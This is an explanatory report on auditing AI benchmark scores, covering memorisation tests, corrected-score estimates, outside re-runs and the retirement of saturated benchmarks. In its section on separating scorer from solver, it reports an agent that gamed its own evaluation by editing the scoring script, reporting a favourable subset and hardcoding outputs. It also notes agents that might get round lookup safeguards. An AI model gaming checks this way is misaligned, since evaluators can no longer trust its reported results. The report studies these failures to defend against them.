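To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the signs of contamination were strong, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

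All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In the clearest published example, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

The other two examples are weaker evidence of memorisation than they first appear. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But the official fix deleted those lines, so the model may have remembered the project's old code rather than the fix. GPT-5.2 correctly stated that the fix made a function stop early if the username or password was missing. The hint it received already mentioned the missing username, so only the mention of the password was unexpected.

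OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, so we can't tell from its results how much of any score came from memory. It also acknowledges that the three models probably differ in capability, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. A model that recites a fix after 15 turns of prompting also might not use that memory in a normal run.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models a task's ID and gradually revealed its description, without giving them access to the code. Human experts judged whether the replies contained anything specific to the task that the prompt had not revealed. Each model showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the fix or the tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because the 65% figure includes cases where the model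 only named the right file or function, which someone familiar with the project could also do.

### Tests that outsiders can run

Outsiders have five main tests for memorisation:

| Test | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| See if the model passes faulty tasks | An audit of the benchmark | The auditors may be wrong, or the model may have guessed what the tests wanted. |
| Ask the model to complete a task from a fragment | The original task texts | A model can remember a question without its answer, or remember an answer that it doesn't recite. |
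| Compare tasks from before and after the training cutoff | Dated tasks and a reliable cutoff date | Newer tasks may be harder or easier. |
| Change the names and numbers | A way to rewrite tasks without changing their difficulty | The model may still recognise the task, or the rewrite may remove useful information. |
| Use newly written tasks | Evidence that the old and new tasks are equally difficult | New tasks may be harder, or may resemble old ones. |

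The fragment test takes the least work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes giving a model the first 60% of a mathematics problem and letting it continue. The tester measures how closely the continuation matches the original text and how often it contains the correct answer. The second measure matters more for a benchmark score. On AIME, a model guessing blindly would get two or more of the 30 answers right only about once in 2,300 attempts. But some fragments contain enough information to work out the answer, so the tester should read them first.

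A similar test removes the tools a task requires. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. When Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on it without web access or extended reasoning, the model scored 24.0%, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. In some of the longer transcripts, it had worked out an answer from general knowledge. In the short ones, 15.1% of answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

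A model's ability to recite a question doesn't prove that memorisation raised its score. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found that models were on average 47.2% less accurate on multiple-choice questions they had memorised than on others, though the memorised questions may have been harder.

Statistical detectors can also look for signs that a model has trained on a particular text, but a clean result means little for current models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated a model, then gave it further reinforcement learning on clean problems, a standard step in building reasoning models. Before this extra training, the best detector averaged 87.3 on a scale where 50 is chance. Afterwards, every detector was less accurate, and some fell close to chance.

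Detectors can also raise false alarms. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested them on OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. One detector gave a high contamination score to GSM8K, whose training questions were in those data, but only slightly lower scores to two benchmarks whose training questions were not.

### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a task written after its training data ended. If it does much worse on these tasks than on older ones, the older ones may have leaked. Comparing older and newer tasks within the benchmark doesn't help when the score is perfect, because the model passed them all. The tester needs newer tasks from the same source, such as the next year's exam.

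The result depends heavily on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models on them, including the one that wrote them. On average, the eight scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. If they had memorised the earlier papers, they should have scored lower on the later ones.

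The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing words from papers' abstracts. On one set, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. On another, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points. The researchers also looked at LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where earlier work had found a clear drop after the cutoff. When a model reworded the problems without changing their solutions, the clear drop disappeared.

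Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the model-written ones.

The researchers therefore stress that the lack of a drop doesn't prove the training data were clean. But a correct answer is better evidence of ability if the question is worded so differently that the model can't recall the source.

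Differences in difficulty between older and newer tasks can hide a drop in scores after the cutoff or create a false one. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings, therefore compared older and newer tasks within each of three difficulty levels. An agent using o4-mini scored 22.5 points lower on newer tasks than on older ones at the easy level, but 5.0 points higher at the medium level and 7.9 points higher at the hard level. *FIRE-Bench* found no consistent advantage for older tasks, but with only 40 tasks spread over six groups, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

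### Changing names and numbers

Rewriting a task tests whether the model can still do it when it looks unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the problem description, renamed files and functions throughout the project, changed the order of code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. The renaming might turn `QuerySet`, a well-known Django name, into `LedgerSuite`. They ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

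| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked data, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the description did not change two of those models' scores and lowered the third's by 2.0 points. A tester who only paraphrases the task text could therefore miss most of the effect.

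The rewritten tasks might simply be harder. To check, the researchers applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model passed 19 tasks (17.27%) in each version. This suggests that the changes didn't make the tasks harder, but doesn't prove it. On the older tasks, the model lost about a quarter of its passes. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

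The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence. The model needed 76% more actions on the rewritten older tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. That suggests the original names had helped it find its way around familiar projects. But this experiment can't fully separate knowing a project well from remembering a particular fix.

Names also contain legitimate clues. Any programmer would look for a bug in username validation in a file called `validators.py`. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested how often Qwen2.5-14B could find the file containing a bug. Its success rate fell from 62.3% to 42.0% when the researchers replaced the file paths, and to 46.7% when they swapped the paths around. Part of this drop may come from losing useful clues rather than from memorisation.

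A model may still be using memorised answers even if its score drops only slightly when the problems are reworded. *Reveree* (2026) found that models could recall the flags of some picoCTF hacking puzzles from the descriptions alone, yet renaming and paraphrasing the puzzles changed no model's solve rate by more than 5 points. These changes don't alter the flag, so a model that recognises the puzzle can still give the memorised answer.

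It is safer to change the task so that the old answer becomes wrong. In a mathematics problem, new numbers may be enough, although a model can still reuse a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore modifies problems so that they require harder skills, but a lower score may then reflect the extra difficulty.

Anthropic rewrote 100 questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and tried to keep the difficulty the same. For example, it asked for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data, but Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So did models from Google and OpenAI. A large effect of memorisation is therefore unlikely, but the new questions may have been slightly easier, which would hide a small effect. Anthropic couldn't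 readily write equivalent questions for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left that score out of its report.

After a perfect score, the tester should also rerun the original tasks. Suppose a model passes each task 97% of the time and happened to get a perfect score on its first run. It will average 97% on a second run of the same tasks, so a 3-point drop on rewritten tasks would not be evidence of memorisation.

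### New tasks of matched difficulty

The most convincing test is a new set of tasks that the model can't have seen. An early example was GSM1k, a set of grade-school problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. It is difficult to show that the new tasks are no harder than the old ones.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. To check for memorised answers on the older AIME 2024, it compares models' scores on that contest with their scores on AIME 2025. It uses human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that people at the same rank in each year are about equally good.

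Many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest. If the 2025 problems had just been harder for models than for people, the gaps might have been similar on both contests, so memorisation is the better explanation.

Even a new contest can contain problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem already online. Most were easier problems, and the researchers concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

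Models can now get near-perfect scores without having memorised the problems. Claude Mythos 5 scored up to 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next stage after AIME, which requires full proofs. The contest took place after Anthropic had collected almost all of the model's training data. Three judging models graded each proof, and the lowest grade counted. This result makes it much more plausible that GPT-5.2 has a high level of real ability, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 solved every AIME 2025 problem without help from memory.

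If no people have taken both tests, an older model can serve as the control. It should have finished training before either set of tasks existed, so that it can't have memorised them. Suppose a new model scores 98% on the old tasks and 86% on the new ones:

- If the older model scores 60% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and the new model's drop suggests memorisation.
- If the older model falls from 60% to 48%, the new tasks are harder. But in the two-parameter model from item response theory, the same increase in difficulty would lower an honest score of 98% only to about 97%. A fall to 86% would still need explaining.

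The comparison assumes that both models find the same tasks hard, so several older models make a better control than one.

Anthropic also used older models to check Claude Mythos Preview's results on three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compared every patch with the official fix and estimated the probability that the solver had memorised the fix, looking for signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any model looked memorised. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points on any of the three.

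Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement over its earlier models. The evidence supports this, although the filter might miss a fix that a model remembered but wrote in different words. Opus 4.6 also came out after SWE-bench Verified, so it may have memorised some of the same fixes. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the gap between the two models than of how much of the 93.9% was achieved without memorisation. It also doesn't explain how Mythos Preview passed at least 51 of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty.

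## Re-measuring and reporting a corrected score

Some checks on a perfect score take minutes and others take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest. If a blank answer passes half the tasks, nobody needs to pay experts to find out that the grader is lenient. The table gives a sensible order, with rough estimates of the effort for a test of about 100 tasks:

| Check | Effort | Reason to stop there |
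|---|---|---|
| Read the conditions of the run and look up other models' scores | Minutes | The developer won't disclose the number of attempts or the omitted tasks. Treat the score as unsupported. |
| Submit blank, wrong and correct answers | Hours | Worthless answers pass many tasks. Repair the grader and start again. |
| Search the transcripts | Hours to days | The model tampered with the scoring on most tasks. Discard the run. |
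| Have experts mark a sample of the accepted answers | Days | The estimate is clearly above or below what the decision requires. |
| Re-run the benchmark independently, then try new tasks | Days to weeks | The score holds, or drops too far to be useful. |

More generally, an evaluator can stop when no likely result of the next check would change the decision. Someone who wants to know if a model is worth a free trial can stop after the first two checks, because the trial will be more informative than an audit. A bank that plans to let a model move money unsupervised should do all five checks.

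Outsiders often can't get the original transcripts or answers, so they have to re-run the benchmark and check those from their own run.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Deliberately wrong answers | Transcripts | Experts' marks for accepted answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Fail | Ordinary work | Right | The score holds on new tasks of equal difficulty. |
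| The test is too easy | Fail | Ordinary work | Right | Small, cheap models also score near the top. |
| Lenient grader | Some pass | Ordinary work with mistakes | Some wrong | Experts mark a larger sample. |
| Mismatched grader | Some pass, and some correct solutions fail | Work that meets the grader's rule but not the task | Some wrong | Experts mark rejected answers too. |
| Answers available during the run | Fail | Look-ups and copying | Right | The score drops once the route is closed. |
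| Answers memorised in training | Fail | Ordinary work, perhaps unusually quick | Right | The score drops on new tasks of equal difficulty. |
| Manipulation of the scoring | Fail unless they include the trick | Changes to the tests or the grader | Wrong or missing | The same work fails under a clean copy of the grader. |
| Selective reporting | Fail | Missing tasks or attempts | Right | The score drops when every task and attempt counts. |

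Mastery and memorisation can look identical until someone tries new tasks, so a score that has passed the first four checks may still come mostly from memorisation. Several explanations for a score can also be true at once.

### A worked audit

Suppose a model passes all 100 tasks of a benchmark with one attempt at each. Blank and wrong answers fail, so the auditors move on to the transcripts:

1. Reviewers find that the model copied a published solution on 12 tasks, which leaves 88.
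2. Experts mark a random 40 of the 88 answers and find 4 wrong, an error rate of 10%.
3. If the same rate applies to all 88, the number of valid solutions is 88 × 0.9, or about 79.
4. For 4 errors in 40, the exact binomial 95% limits on the error rate are 2.8% and 23.7%. The number of valid solutions is therefore between 88 × (1 − 0.237) and 88 × (1 − 0.028), or roughly 67 to 86.

This range is rough because the binomial formula treats the 40 answers as a sample from an endless supply. Its upper end is actually impossible, since the experts have already found 4 wrong answers and at most 84 can be right. The hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing 40 answers from only 88, gives 71 to 84. The auditors could report:

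> The grader accepted all 100 answers, but the model had copied 12 of them, and experts found errors in 4 of 40 chosen at random from the other 88. We therefore estimate that the model validly solved 79 tasks (95% range: 71 to 84).

An auditor who has only the binomial formula can give 67 to 86 and call it rough.

Both checks were needed. Reading the transcripts alone would have left a score of 88, while expert marking alone would have given about 91 because the copied answers are correct.

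Someone who saw only the original score of 1.0 would have believed that the model solved every task itself, when it probably didn't on about 21 of them. Using the usual lower bound, they would have expected it to fail at most 3% of similar tasks. They would also have ranked it above a rival with an audited score of 90, and might have abandoned the benchmark as saturated when it could still measure improvement.

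The range covers only sampling error. If the reviewers missed some copying, the true number is lower. The model may also be able to solve some of the 12 tasks on which it copied, so the auditors should re-run those without access to the solutions. If it then solves 8 of them, it can probably solve about 87 of the 100. The auditors should report that figure in a separate sentence because it comes from a second run.

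If the decision requires 60 valid solutions, the auditors can stop. If it requires 75, the range includes both passing and failing scores, so the experts should mark the remaining 48 answers.

### What an outside re-run can settle

Two honest runs of the same benchmark can rank models differently. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compares its own results on the 731 public tasks with the developers' figures. It ran every model with the same simple command-line software:

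| Model | Developer's figure | Common setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the developers' reported scores but trails by 6.2 in the common setup. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it scored 54.7%, which is 3 points below OpenAI's reported score and close enough for the difference to be due to chance. A re-run should therefore use the developer's setup to test a reported score and a common setup to compare models.

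To stop agents from looking up the official fixes, CAIS blocked the main addresses of GitHub, which hosts the projects, and moved each project's history to a hidden folder until grading. The folder is still on the machine where the agent works, so an agent that searches the whole disk might find it. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around its safeguards.

### Separating the scorer from the solver

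An agent that calculates its own score can inflate it. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve on the best existing machine learning models on published scientific benchmarks. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agent received the original code and data and reported its own results. It gamed the evaluation on five tasks, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set, changing the scoring script, or writing the final outputs directly into the code.

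The researchers then built AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, which divides the work among three agents:

1. The solver improves the model using only training and validation data, and saves its best version.
2. A scoring agent runs the saved model on held-out test data with a standard script. It works in a separate container that shares no files with the solver's.
3. An auditing agent reads the logs of both and looks for signs of cheating.

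The auditors flagged none of the runs. To test for bias towards models from the same company, the researchers had auditors from three companies re-examine 40 runs, and all 120 verdicts were clean. All three auditors also caught the gaming in each of the five pilot cases.

However, by the formula for a perfect score, an auditor that catches five out of five cases may have a true detection rate as low as 55%. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out subtler misconduct, such as a self-serving reading of the task. And because they both cleaned up the tasks and separated the roles, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the separation.

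Separation mainly prevents a solver from seeing the test data or altering the score, but it doesn't fix a poor metric or a faulty test set. In one AGENT4SCI benchmark, where agents map farm terraces from satellite images, about 10% of the test set was missing because of licensing restrictions, mostly the hardest terrain. The published model scored 69.9 on the remaining data, compared with 57.2 in the original paper. The researchers disclosed the difference and measured each agent's improvement against the higher score.

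### Getting information back when the score holds up

If a perfect score survives these checks, the next step is to find a measurement on which good models still differ. The most direct way is to write harder tasks, ideally ones that current models pass about half the time. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a company that makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at short coding problems and didn't cover the longer, more complex work where the model had improved. Qodo then built a new test of such work and got a much clearer picture of the progress.

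Finer scoring can separate models on the same tasks. Partial credit helps when models fail, since a support agent that identifies the problem but gets the refund wrong is better than one that fails at both. When every model completes every step, partial credit can't separate them, so testers have to measure something else, such as time, cost or the quality of the work.

A second benchmark of the same skill guards against faults in the first if it uses a different kind of grader. Two benchmarks that both rely on incomplete software tests may accept the same bad code. But if a model scores 100% on the first benchmark and 80% on the second, the second may have harder tasks. Marking the same answers with both graders shows how much of the gap comes from the grading.

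Testers can also keep the tasks and repeat the runs. If errors are independent, small differences in reliability become large ones under repetition:

| Chance of success in one run | All of 10 runs | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repeating a benchmark also shows whether a model fails the same tasks each time or fails at random. Suppose two models each average 99% on 100 tasks over 100 runs. The first always fails the same task and never fails the other 99. The second has a 1% chance of failing each task on each run, so there are only about 37 tasks it never fails. Users can learn to avoid the task the first model fails, but they have to check all of the second model's answers.

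Proving high reliability takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails a task less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind used repetition to measure consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

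They estimated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four prompts four times, for 16 answers in all. If it got a prompt right in c of the six runs, the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the c correct ones. A prompt with six correct runs out of six scores 15/15, or 1, and a prompt with five scores 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so a single mistake in 24 runs cuts it from 1 to one third.

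| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 100.0% | 44.7% |

Fourteen of the 18 models scored 100.0% when only one of 16 attempts had to be correct, but the same 14 scored between 44.7% and 92.4% when all 16 had to be. Whether the test could still show improvement therefore depended on how attempts were counted. The lenient rule also hid most of the effect of extra reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35.3% to 67.6% under the strict rule but only from 99.3% to 100.0% under the lenient one.

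About half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four prompt variants, so repeating a single variant would often have missed the problem.

These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. They acknowledge that this makes the exam a search for blind spots. There is also no human score to compare with 92.4%. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody answered whole families of questions repeatedly.

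The grading also needs checking. A Gemini model marked the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the prompts each model had failed and judged that only about 3% of the rejected answers might be correct. The review did not cover accepted answers, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

### Keep, repair, extend or retire

The owner of a benchmark with perfect scores has four options:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
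|---|---|---|
| Keep | The skill still matters and the grader is sound. | The test can't rank the best models. |
| Repair | The faults are limited, and the rest of the tasks are good. | New scores aren't comparable with old ones. |
| Extend | The grader is sound but the tasks are too easy. | Harder tasks are expensive and may test a different skill. |
| Retire | Faults or leaks are widespread, or the skill no longer matters. | Users lose a long record of comparable scores. |

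A saturated test can still reveal when an update breaks something, which is the reason to keep it. Suppose a model passes each of 100 tasks 99.9% of the time, and the developer investigates whenever it fails two or more. About 0.5% of runs will raise a false alarm. If an update lowers the pass rate to 97%, one run has an 81% chance of catching the drop. This method works only if the grader is sound. If the grader accepts 90% of wrong answers, a fall in true accuracy from 100% to 90% lowers the score by only one percentage point.

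*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, wrong answer keys, obsolete tasks, outdated assumptions, and changes in what words or labels mean. It recommends repairing a benchmark when the owner can remove leaked questions or rebalance the data, and retiring it fully when the task is no longer relevant. Sometimes only part of a benchmark needs to be withdrawn. The paper cites an audit of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in about 6.5% of questions overall.

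They set no numerical thresholds, so owners still have to use judgment. Saturation alone seems a weak reason to retire a test, since the test may still catch regressions. Contamination is a stronger reason when the leak can't be isolated.

The history of SWE-bench shows that a repair may not last. To repair the original benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but it stopped reporting scores on that version 18 months later. It now favours tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the work. Such tests are harder to leak and depend less on brittle software checks, but they cost much more to run.

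Owners who change a benchmark should give it a new version number, and San Joaquin and colleagues want that number reported with every score. They also want a public notice explaining what was wrong, which parts remain valid and how to interpret past scores. Re-running a few older models on both versions would help show how much of a change in scores comes from the revision.

Owners and developers may resist these steps because a repair can invalidate a company's past claims and retirement can damage the reputation of the benchmark's creators. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose that government agencies or industry panels also be able to list a benchmark as withdrawn, and that its creators be able to appeal.
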